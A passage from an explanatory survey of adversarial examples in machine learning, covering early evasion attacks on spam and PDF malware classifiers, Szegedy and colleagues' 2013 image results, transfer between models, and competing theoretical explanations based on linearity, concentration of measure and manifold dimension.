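Biggio and several co-workers designed such an attack the same year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a repost of the 2013 paper, start from the discriminant function g(x), which is the classifier's score before it becomes a label. A negative score means "legitimate" and any other score means "malicious". Given a malicious input x₀, the attacker solves

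minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance that suits the application, such as the number of changed words, and d_max is the most the attacker can change. The attacker tries to push g as low as possible instead of stopping just below zero. If an input barely crosses the boundary, the defender can catch it by moving the threshold slightly.

The attack finds an approximate solution using essentially the same projected gradient descent that Mądry and colleagues studied in deep networks four years later. Each step moves x a small, fixed distance in the direction that lowers g fastest, using the full gradient rather than only its signs. The projection keeps x within d_max of x₀, and the attack stops when the score no longer falls noticeably.

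Biggio and colleagues say Golland's "discriminative directions" inspired their approach. That technique, from 2002, finds the direction in which to move an input so that it looks more like the other class. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the method reduces to a good word attack. For SVMs and small neural networks, Biggio and colleagues derived the gradients.

Plain descent has a weakness. It can carry x into a region with hardly any training data, where training puts almost no constraint on g. The score may level off there while it is still positive, which leaves the attack stuck. Attackers who have only an estimate of g can trust it least in such regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls x towards known legitimate inputs, and minimised

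F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k( (x − xᵢ)/h ).

The sum runs over n legitimate examples xᵢ, and k measures similarity, which shrinks with distance at a rate set by h. Up to scale, the sum estimates how densely legitimate inputs are packed around x, and λ sets how much weight this density gets. They called the term "mimicry". With it, the attack usually takes a less direct route and changes more features, but is less likely to get stuck.

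They also considered an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but not its weights or training data. This attacker collects other examples from the same source, submits them to the target and records the labels. The attacker then trains a surrogate classifier on the labelled examples, runs the descent on the surrogate and sends the result to the target. Graham-Cumming's second filter had done something similar for a single mailbox.

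**Handwritten digits.** The first demonstration made an SVM trained on only 100 digits classify an MNIST 3 as a 7. The attack could change the image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, equivalent to switching about 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the altered digit fooled the classifier but only weakly resembled a 7. With mimicry, it looked like a blend of a 3 and a 7. The example was illustrative, and the paper gives no success rate for digits.

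Biggio and colleagues' main experiment, on PDF malware, used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split evenly between training and testing. Each feature was the number of times a keyword occurred in the file's internal structure. Removing a keyword can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. The researchers set each classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files.

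Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time. In most cases the attack kept adding the same keyword, "/Linearized", because it had the largest weight. Evading SVMs with an RBF kernel needed more added keywords. Neural networks with one hidden layer at first appeared much more robust still, because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack could not start on many files. Mimicry gave the attack a direction to follow, and it then evaded the networks much more often. Mimicry also helped against some of the RBF classifiers, but it slowed the attack on linear ones.

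The surrogate attack was only slightly less successful than the attack with full knowledge, even though the attacker had just 100 examples. The test somewhat favored the attacker, because the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target and was trained on the same kind of files. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

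### Did the field begin in 2014?

According to Biggio and Roli, the "primary misconception" about attacks against machine learning is that research on them began in 2014, when the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared at a conference. Both worked on the earlier attacks and stand to gain credit for them, but they are clearly right about the dates. The spam papers of 2004 and 2005 already include an attacker with a cost function, a search for the evasion that minimizes that cost, and a filter trained to expect it. NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007.

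They also make the stronger claim that work on deep networks was "re-discovering well-known phenomena", which is largely true of the methods. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label, a problem Dalvi and colleagues had posed for spam with a different measure of size. The 2013 paper on evasion had already used surrogate models and iterated gradient steps with a projection. The arms race also carried over to deep networks, where researchers repeatedly defeated new defences by adjusting their attacks.

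The claim is weaker for the central finding about images. Successful gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers were new in 2013, and specialists had recently believed that one such classifier was truly resistant. Biggio and Roli call the two groups' work a "parallel discovery", which fits the dates better than rediscovery. The 2013 paper specifies a linear kernel for the digits, and its evidence against nonlinear classifiers comes from the PDF files. Biggio and Roli nevertheless credit it with the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, and Biggio's keynote labels the digit classifier an RBF SVM.

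The earlier attackers also did not need to hide their changes from people, since an advertisement can still sell a product with a paragraph of innocent words below it. Most experiments before 2013 therefore limited how much an attacker could change but did not test whether people could see the changes.

Most of the features in these filters were also discrete. Lowd and Meek's filters used nearly 290,000 features, almost twice as many as a standard ImageNet input has, but a word is either in a message or not, so the smallest possible change is adding or removing one word. Results on spam therefore could not show what happens when every feature changes by a tiny amount. Pixel values allow such changes, but the 2013 digit attack limited the total change to the image, not the change to each pixel.

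Finally, nearly all the targeted classifiers had only two classes, and the attacker wanted errors in only one direction. It is easy to understand why adding words such as "campus" to spam works, because "legitimate" is a very broad category and those words are more common in legitimate mail. The altered photograph of the panda, by contrast, has no visible feature that suggests a gibbon.

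## What was expected and what was surprising in the 2013 results

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to see what a deep network had learned to look for, whereas the people who attacked spam and PDF filters wanted to know how secure those filters were. To find out, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected to see significant changes to the background or the object's structure. Instead, the altered images looked the same as the originals.

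The paper appeared in December 2013, but the work began earlier. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says his first written record of it is an email from 2012. He was a co-author and coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper.

### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

Take an image x, with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r that solves

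minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The last condition keeps every pixel value between black and white. This attack looks for the distance to the nearest image that gets the label l, whereas later attacks such as PGD fix a cap ε on the size of the change and look for an error within it.

In practice, nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so the researchers minimised c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l), where L is the loss for the label l. A larger c puts more weight on keeping the perturbation small and less on reaching the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, and searched for a value of c that gave a small perturbation with the label they wanted. The method can miss a smaller perturbation, so the nearest error may be closer to x than the one it finds.

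"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a search for adversarial examples on AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet network of Krizhevsky and colleagues), a car detector built on a network that had learned from ten million YouTube images, and several small MNIST classifiers. The search succeeded on every image tried. The paper's AlexNet examples were chosen at random, and the network labels all of them "ostrich".

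"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured distortion by squaring the change to each pixel value, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The average distortion over 64 AlexNet images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Fooling the MNIST classifiers took larger changes, with averages between 0.058 and 0.14, but the digits stayed readable.

Random changes had a much weaker effect. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, which left the digits hardly readable. The classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to 0%. The 0% is partly a result of the method, since the search continues until the label changes, but it was surprising that so little distortion was needed.

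### The expectation that failed

Researchers already believed that deep networks could generalise far beyond their training images. A network might recognise a car from a new angle, for example, even though the picture differs from every training image at almost every pixel. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this view rested on a simpler assumption, that for some small radius ε, a network would confidently give the correct label to any image within ε of a training image. Many older methods rest on the same smoothness assumption, including the SVMs with RBF kernels that researchers had used to detect malicious PDF files.

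The assumption failed even on the training images. Two of the MNIST networks labelled every training digit correctly, but for each digit the search found a slightly altered version that the network mislabelled. The average distortion was about 0.06.

The researchers were puzzled that a network could do so well on test images and still fail on images that looked identical to the test images. They suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers. A number picked at random from an interval is almost certain to be irrational, but every interval contains rational numbers, however short it is. Similarly, adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to virtually every test image. The researchers did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

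The comparison can't be literally true. A network's scores change continuously as the pixels change, so if the correct label wins by a clear margin, it also wins throughout some small neighbourhood of the image. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) adds the objection that linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. A two-class linear classifier has a single flat decision boundary, so its errors cannot be scattered in tiny pockets.

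Three of the six classifiers in Szegedy and colleagues' main MNIST experiment were linear and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The classifier with the weakest penalty misclassified 7.4% of unaltered test digits, and an average distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool it. The classifier with an extreme penalty required an average distortion of 0.14, but it misclassified 20% of unaltered digits.

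Adversarial examples don't require a deep network, although many readers took them for a defect of deep networks. Andrej Karpathy argued this in March 2015, in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, writing that the core flaw extends to "simple, shallow, good old-fashioned Linear Classifiers". Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, agreed only in part. They found that linear classifiers do not always have the problem, and that when they do, their adversarial examples differ from those of deep networks, so the cause may not be the same.

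The linear results also suggest that the effect could have been found earlier. Calculating the distance from an image to a flat boundary takes one line of algebra, and anyone with a linear classifier and the MNIST digits could have done it in the late 1990s.

### Errors that different models share

Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect that the exact perturbation would result from chance in one training run. If so, an image altered to fool one model should not fool another. They tested this by giving each model the images made to fool the others. The table shows error rates on MNIST training digits for four of the six models. Each network has two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in the small network and 200 in the large one.

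| Digits altered to fool | Average distortion | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, extreme penalty | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Linear, extreme penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% |
| Small network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Large network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% |
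| No model (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% entries only confirm that the search worked on the model it targeted. The other entries need to be compared with the top row. The linear classifier with the extreme penalty misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered to fool the small network, but it also misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered digits, so nothing transferred. The large network gives clearer evidence of transfer, because it made no errors on unaltered or noisy digits but misclassified 6.6% of the small network's adversarial examples. The perturbations that transferred best were also the largest, at 0.14, so their size may explain some of their success.

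The models in this table all learned from the same digits, which might explain why they share mistakes. To test this, the researchers split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of the same design, one on each half, and a third network with different layer sizes on the first half. Each network mislabelled about 2% of unaltered test digits.

Test digits altered to fool the first network caused 5.9% errors in the network trained on the other half of the training data, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The effect is weak, but the search stops as soon as an image crosses the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Enlarged perturbations made for the second network caused 27%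 errors in the first. Error rates were much higher between two networks that had the same training data but different layer sizes, at 96% and 98%.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that adversarial examples made for one network remain hard for others to classify, even when those networks were trained with different settings or, "most surprisingly", on different data. The effect is real, but it is much stronger between networks that share training data.

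### The argument that nobody should have been surprised

Some researchers have replied that the results follow from how classifiers learn. Their argument can be put in three steps:

1. Training constrains only the average error on the training distribution.
2. Deliberately altered images have almost no probability under that distribution.
3. A search guided by the model itself finds errors wherever they exist.

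A search will therefore find errors, and a good test score is no evidence that it won't.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented much of this argument to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon on 13 November 2014. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he points out that even ten million images leave big gaps in a space with so many dimensions. Training the network to do well on those images takes no account of how it behaves a tiny distance away from them, so it "is doing exactly what it's designed to do". One listener, Martin Azizyan, added that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of points without affecting its average error.

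Goodfellow and colleagues wrote a month later that standard training does not require a network to resist adversarial examples. In 2018, Biggio and Roli described errors in regions with little training data as "a simple consequence" of assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution. A classifier can give such regions any label while barely increasing its training loss.

The network labels most test images correctly, even though they lie in the gaps between training images, usually much further from any training image than an adversarial example is from its original. The loss does not cover these gaps, so something else must constrain the network there, such as its architecture or the way training adjusts the weights. It was reasonable to hope that this would also keep the label steady very close to a training image. In most directions it does, since random noise of 0.1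 caused no errors in two of the networks.

Filling the gaps with noisy copies does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with random noise of up to 0.25 added to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method then caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so Shalizi could fairly answer that the gaps that matter were still empty, but that would not explain why those few directions are so harmful.

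Few people dispute that adversarial examples are rare in nature. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a reply to common misconceptions, Goodfellow calls them "very unlikely to occur naturally". But any exact photograph is also extremely improbable, so the rarity of a single image means little. The argument from rarity needs the whole set of mislabelled images to be improbable. A low test error already establishes that, but it doesn't show how close those images are to ordinary photographs.

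The claim about searches is the weakest as a general rule. Two of the attacks on PDF detectors, one of them guided by gradients, had failed on many files, although better attacks later evaded the same types of classifier. The 2013 search succeeded on every image, but this was a discovery about those particular networks, and nobody could have deduced it from the search's use of gradients.

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, reached the same conclusion by a different argument in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, written after the first wave of press coverage. He argued that nearly every learned model can be fooled, so "perhaps, we should not be surprised" that deep networks can be too. An attacker can fool a logistic regression with thousands of features by pushing one of them to an extreme value, and may be able to fool a decision tree by flipping one yes-or-no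 feature.

Lipton conceded that images are different because pixel values have limits. This is a large concession, since an attacker who can change each pixel by only a step or two cannot use extreme values. He also assumed that attackers would need access to the model, although the 2013 paper had already shown that adversarial examples transfer between models.

### What the argument does not predict

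The argument implies that a thorough search will find errors somewhere, but it doesn't establish how many images have an error close by. A network that mislabels 2% of its test images could have errors within a barely visible distance of another 1%, or of all the rest, and the argument's three steps are equally consistent with both. Szegedy and colleagues found errors close to every image they tried.

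It also does not predict that models will share their errors. If training leaves the labels in some regions undecided, one might expect two networks trained on different digits to label those regions differently. The one precedent for transfer was the surrogate attack of Biggio and colleagues on PDF detectors, in which surrogate and target were the same type of classifier. *Learning Securely*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by 2016 researchers had observed transfer between five common types of algorithm, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest neighbours, and still did not fully understand why it happened.

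The high confidence of the wrong answers is also left unexplained. In a region that training has left undecided, a network could just as well give several labels similar probabilities. But the maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked on MNIST in 2014 had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. In *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, Wang and Raj (2017) find it "not surprising" that networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, since a network usually has to output some label. The high confidence, sometimes above 99%, seems to them a sign that networks and people learn in fundamentally different ways.

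If ordinary overfitting had caused the errors, the usual remedies should have reduced them. Goodfellow lists several that his group tried without success, including weight decay, added noise and averaging the outputs of several models.

### Unsurprising now, but not predicted then

Everyone who said the results should surprise nobody said so after they were published. Shalizi spoke eleven months after the paper appeared, and Lipton and Karpathy wrote later still. Their arguments may well be right, but they already knew what they had to explain, so the arguments are not evidence that anyone had expected the effect.

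The older work supported the prediction that an attacker who could study a learned classifier would probably find a way past it, but it gave no reason to think that the necessary change to a photograph would be invisible. Szegedy and colleagues expected visible changes. The security researchers Šrndić and Laskov thought that nonlinearity protected a classifier. Biggio and colleagues showed that it did not, but the changes they made to an image of a digit were plainly visible.

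The surprise also lasted. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in December 2014 that the cause had been "a mystery", and Tanay and Griffin still called the effect a "surprising weakness" in August 2016. Shalizi thought the effect could be explained, but in his notebook *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, begun in 2018, he called it the most interesting thing to have come out of the revival of neural networks.

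According to Goodfellow, nobody noticed adversarial examples sooner because, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes that one more was of no interest. This would also explain why the linear case went unnoticed for so long, since few people would have been surprised by another mistake from a classifier that misread 7% of digits.

At Shalizi's talk, another listener, David Choi, wondered whether the effect might be a general property of spaces with very many dimensions, where most points could lie close to some decision boundary. His guess addressed why such small changes are enough to change the classification, which is the part of the results that the argument from training explains least.

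## Why tiny changes are enough in images with many pixels

A simple version of Choi's guess about high-dimensional spaces relies only on addition. A photograph in the usual ImageNet format has 150,528 pixel values, and an attacker can change all of them at once. Each change may be too small to see, but if a classifier adds up its inputs, the changes can combine to shift its output by a large amount.

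### How small changes add up

Take a linear classifier with two classes and weights w₁ to wₙ, in which the sign of a single score decides the label. Adding a perturbation r to the image changes the score by

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

As in the fast gradient sign method, the most damaging choice under an L-infinity cap is rᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), which makes each term ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

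ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this argument in 2014. The cap on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, while the effect on the score can grow in proportion to n.

With n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, which is one step of an 8-bit pixel value, the score changes by about 5.9. In a logistic regression, that is enough to turn 95% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other. With the same ε and mean weight, the score for an image of CIFAR-10 size would change by only 0.12.

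Random changes are far weaker because they mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by ε, about half of the changes raise the score and the rest lower it. When all weights have the same size, the typical net effect is ε · m · √n, or about 0.015. The aligned perturbation has 388 times as much effect, although it changes each pixel value by the same amount. This helps explain why heavy random noise did so little damage in the 2013 experiments.

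The error of the logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The most damaging perturbation was the pattern of the signs of the model's weights, added to images of one digit and subtracted from images of the other. A person looking at this pattern would not readily guess that it was related to 3s and 7s.

The formula leaves out the image's starting score. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the shift must be compared with the image's distance from the decision boundary. A shift of 5.9 does not change the label if the score was 50, and a larger image may well start with a larger score.

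Adding pixels does not by itself make a linear classifier easier to fool. Suppose someone replaces each pixel in every image with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels and gives each copy a quarter of the original pixel's weight. All scores stay the same. The number of pixel values, n, is four times as large, but the mean weight, m, is a quarter of what it was, so ε · m · n stays the same too.

The argument also requires that ordinary images match the pattern of weights only weakly. A perturbation that matches it perfectly can then outweigh a picture with far greater contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", a message hidden in an image by chance. The condition clearly held for the 3s and 7s. The 2018 paper goes beyond its objection and concludes that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples at all when the norm of the perturbation is capped.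 That is hard to reconcile with the 99% error rate on those digits, even though the changes to them were visible.

### Are deep networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Designers chose them because nearly linear functions are easier to train. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the pixels.

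"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives some evidence that neural networks respond almost linearly to changes in their input. As an MNIST image of a 4 moved further in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, a maxout network's scores followed nearly straight lines. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes (ε), so adversarial examples filled broad regions rather than small, scattered pockets.

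The linear view may also explain why images altered to fool one network can fool others. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same task, their weights should be similar, and so should the perturbations that fool them. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is much less linear, gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 54.3% of the time. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks mislabelled 87.9% of digits altered to fool one of its members.

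The RBF network was also less confident when it was wrong. It mislabelled 55.4% of the digits altered by the fast method, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those wrong labels. However, this kind of network generalises poorly, and the researchers could not train deep versions that both resisted the attack and fitted the training data well.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm finds every point where the straight line between two images crosses from one linear region of the network into another. The line between an image and its adversarial copy crossed many regions, whereas both would lie in the same region if the network were strictly linear around the image.

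The crossings were also denser in the direction of the attack than in random directions. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's two sets of tests, the median ratio of the two densities was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. Crossings would matter little if the slopes hardly changed, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance. They were therefore more linear, contrary to what the "too linear" explanation would suggest.

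Sotoudeh and Thakur say that their results falsify the fundamental assumption behind the linear explanation. The results do refute the idea that a trained network behaves like a single linear function between an image and its adversarial copy. The success of iterated attacks is also evidence against that idea.

Small changes still add up when the slopes vary, because the total change in a score along a line is the average slope times the distance. Suppose that in the example above the slopes change so much that only 60% of the pixel changes, on average, still push the score in the harmful direction. The net shift falls to a fifth of 5.9, or about 1.2, which is still almost 80 times the typical effect of random signs. A network's vulnerability therefore depends on how steeply the score changes when many pixels change together, not on how close to linear the network is. This also fits the robust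 networks, since a linear function with small weights is very hard to fool.

### Concentration of measure

A different argument uses only geometry and applies to every classifier. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point outside a region covering at least half the space is close to that region. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

On an ordinary globe, the northern half plus a strip south of the equator 0.05 times the radius wide covers 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a half plus a strip of the same width covers at least 98.7%, according to a bound used by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* Almost all of the southern half therefore lies within that short distance of the equator.

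By the isoperimetric inequality, of all regions covering half the sphere, a half sphere gains the least area when a strip of fixed width is added around its edge. The argument therefore applies whatever the shape of a classifier's decision boundary. If one label covers at most half of the sphere, the other labels together cover at least half, so nearly every point with the first label is close to a point with another.

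Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues proved a separate theorem for the cube. It makes three assumptions:

- The classifier gives a label to every point of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ.
- Images of class c follow a probability density that nowhere exceeds a number U.
- The classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube's volume.

Draw an image x at random from class c. With probability at least

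1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either mislabels x or gives a different label to some point within an L2 distance ε of x. (The published statement has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from the proof.)

U measures how tightly the class is packed. If its images were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. An L2 distance of 1 is very short, since two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are typically about 22.6 apart. In the ImageNet format, a change of that length, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by about two thirds of an 8-bit step.

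But real classes are packed far more tightly than images spread evenly over the cube, which look like television static. Suppose the images in a class used only the middle half of the brightness range at each of 3,072 pixel values, and filled that smaller cube evenly. U would then be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the full cube. Under the L-infinity norm, the bound guarantees nothing at the usual cap of 8/255, even when U is 1.

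Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption about how images arise instead. They suppose that a generator g turns a list z of d independent, normally distributed random numbers into an image g(z). The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L · t. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images that lie within η of an image with a different label is at least

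1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical norm is at least √(d − 1). With L = 1 and d = 10,000, changing an image by about 2% of the norm is therefore enough to alter most labels.

Under the same assumptions, if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, nearly as many images as before have a small perturbation that changes both classifiers' labels. The guaranteed share falls by only 2δ. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so many adversarial perturbations would have to transfer between them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the same isoperimetric inequality to link a classifier's errors on noisy images to misclassified images close to the originals.

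### Networks that have not been trained

Other theorems make almost no assumptions about images but apply only to networks with random weights, as before training. Because such a network has not learned to classify images correctly, these theorems define an adversarial example as a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output.

Researchers had already proved results of this kind for fully connected networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extends them to random convolutional networks, including ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The proof applies an isoperimetric inequality to rotations of the input to show that, with high probability, an adversarial example exists within a distance of order 1/√d relative to the input's norm. But d is the number of channels at each position, not the number of pixels. A colour photograph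 has only three channels, far too few for the guarantee to be meaningful. The proof also gives no method for finding the example.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that for a fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of constant length flips the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. If most of the n input values are not close to zero, the input's norm grows with √n while the step's length stays the same, so the relative change shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For 150,528 values, 1/√n is 0.26%, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. They also showed that no essentially smaller distance is possible in general.

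The idea of the proof is close to the linear explanation. With high probability, three things hold:

1. The size of the output is at most some constant a.
2. The length of the gradient is at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3 as one follows the gradient over that distance, so the output changes by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. In these networks, the slope stays nearly constant over that distance, unlike in the trained networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured.

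The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions (which excludes ReLU), and enough channels in every layer, including the input. In addition, no layer can be much wider than the one before it. The theorem proves that a network can be extremely sensitive before any training, so learning cannot be the only source of such sensitivity. But training changes the weights, and neither theorem establishes that the sensitivity remains afterwards.

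### Larger versions of the same pictures

ImageNet classifiers are easier to fool than MNIST classifiers, but ImageNet and MNIST images differ in much more than size. To isolate the effect of size, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the image's norm. If each block is b pixels wide, both the norm and the L2 distance needed to fool every possible classifier grow by a factor of b.

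Networks trained in the ordinary way nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. Networks trained on adversarial examples behaved as the theorem predicts and withstood perturbations about twice as large each time the width and height doubled. For these digits, the extra weakness therefore came from ordinary training, not the number of pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared networks trained on images of digits, enlarged to 3,136 pixel values, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without training on adversarial examples. The researchers attribute the difference to the photographs' greater complexity, since their neighbouring pixels are less alike.

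Larger photographs contain more detail, unlike enlarged digits, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from high-resolution images and shrank them to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to the program that made them. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of architecture (four), defence (none or one of three), image size and dataset. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

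Larger images needed smaller changes per pixel. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change fell about sixfold on the food photographs and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated pictures. The drop is smaller without squaring. On the food photographs, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The total L2 norm of the perturbation rose from about 2 to 5, but more slowly than the norm of the image.

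The best food classifiers at every size had been trained on adversarial examples, so this result differs from the one on enlarged digits. One possible reason is that larger photographs contain fine detail that a network can learn to use and an attacker can then alter. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, and the researchers suggest that the classifier may depend on weaker cues in those pictures.

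Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label also became easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem on the cube to these targeted attacks and found that they need only a modest extra distance. For a target label covering a thousandth of the cube, the extra distance is about 1.5, regardless of the number of pixels. Like the original, the extended theorem applies only if the classes are not too tightly packed. In the experiments, though, the additional distortion needed for a targeted attack did shrink as images grew.

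### How much of image space one class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study how many dimensions each class fills inside the network. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs the network assigns to that class with confidence above a threshold, usually 90%. For "cat", this includes every image the network confidently labels a cat, whether or not it looks like one.

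To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

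The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. It was about 10 for the natural images in a class, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. A standard ImageNet network filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. The researchers argue that a set filling nearly all of image space must pass close to any picture, so a small change is enough to reach the set.

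Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had manifolds that filled fewer dimensions. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, and most samples from their manifolds still looked like noise. A few classes with unusually low dimension, such as "horse" and "deer" in one of the most robust networks, produced recognisable animals.

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the manifold's high dimension. They support this with a simplified model that treats the manifold as an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to 50. Dimension determines distance in this model, but the evidence that it does so in real networks is weaker.

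The sampling method is the main difficulty. If a network is fragile, a slight change to a noise image is enough to make the network confident, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 may therefore be mostly another sign that the network is easy to fool, rather than an independent cause of it.

A second problem is that the 90% confidence threshold could by itself lower the measured dimension for robust networks. These networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence in the CIFAR-10 images they label correctly, so the threshold restricts their samples to unusually extreme images. The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because it compares everything the network accepts as a cat with actual photographs of cats. People would accept many other pictures too, including drawings and noisy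 copies.

The correlation across 18 networks doesn't show whether lower dimension causes higher robust accuracy, because training for robustness could change both. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly, without training on adversarial examples, and see whether robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks had been trained this way.

### Why high dimension does not make failure inevitable

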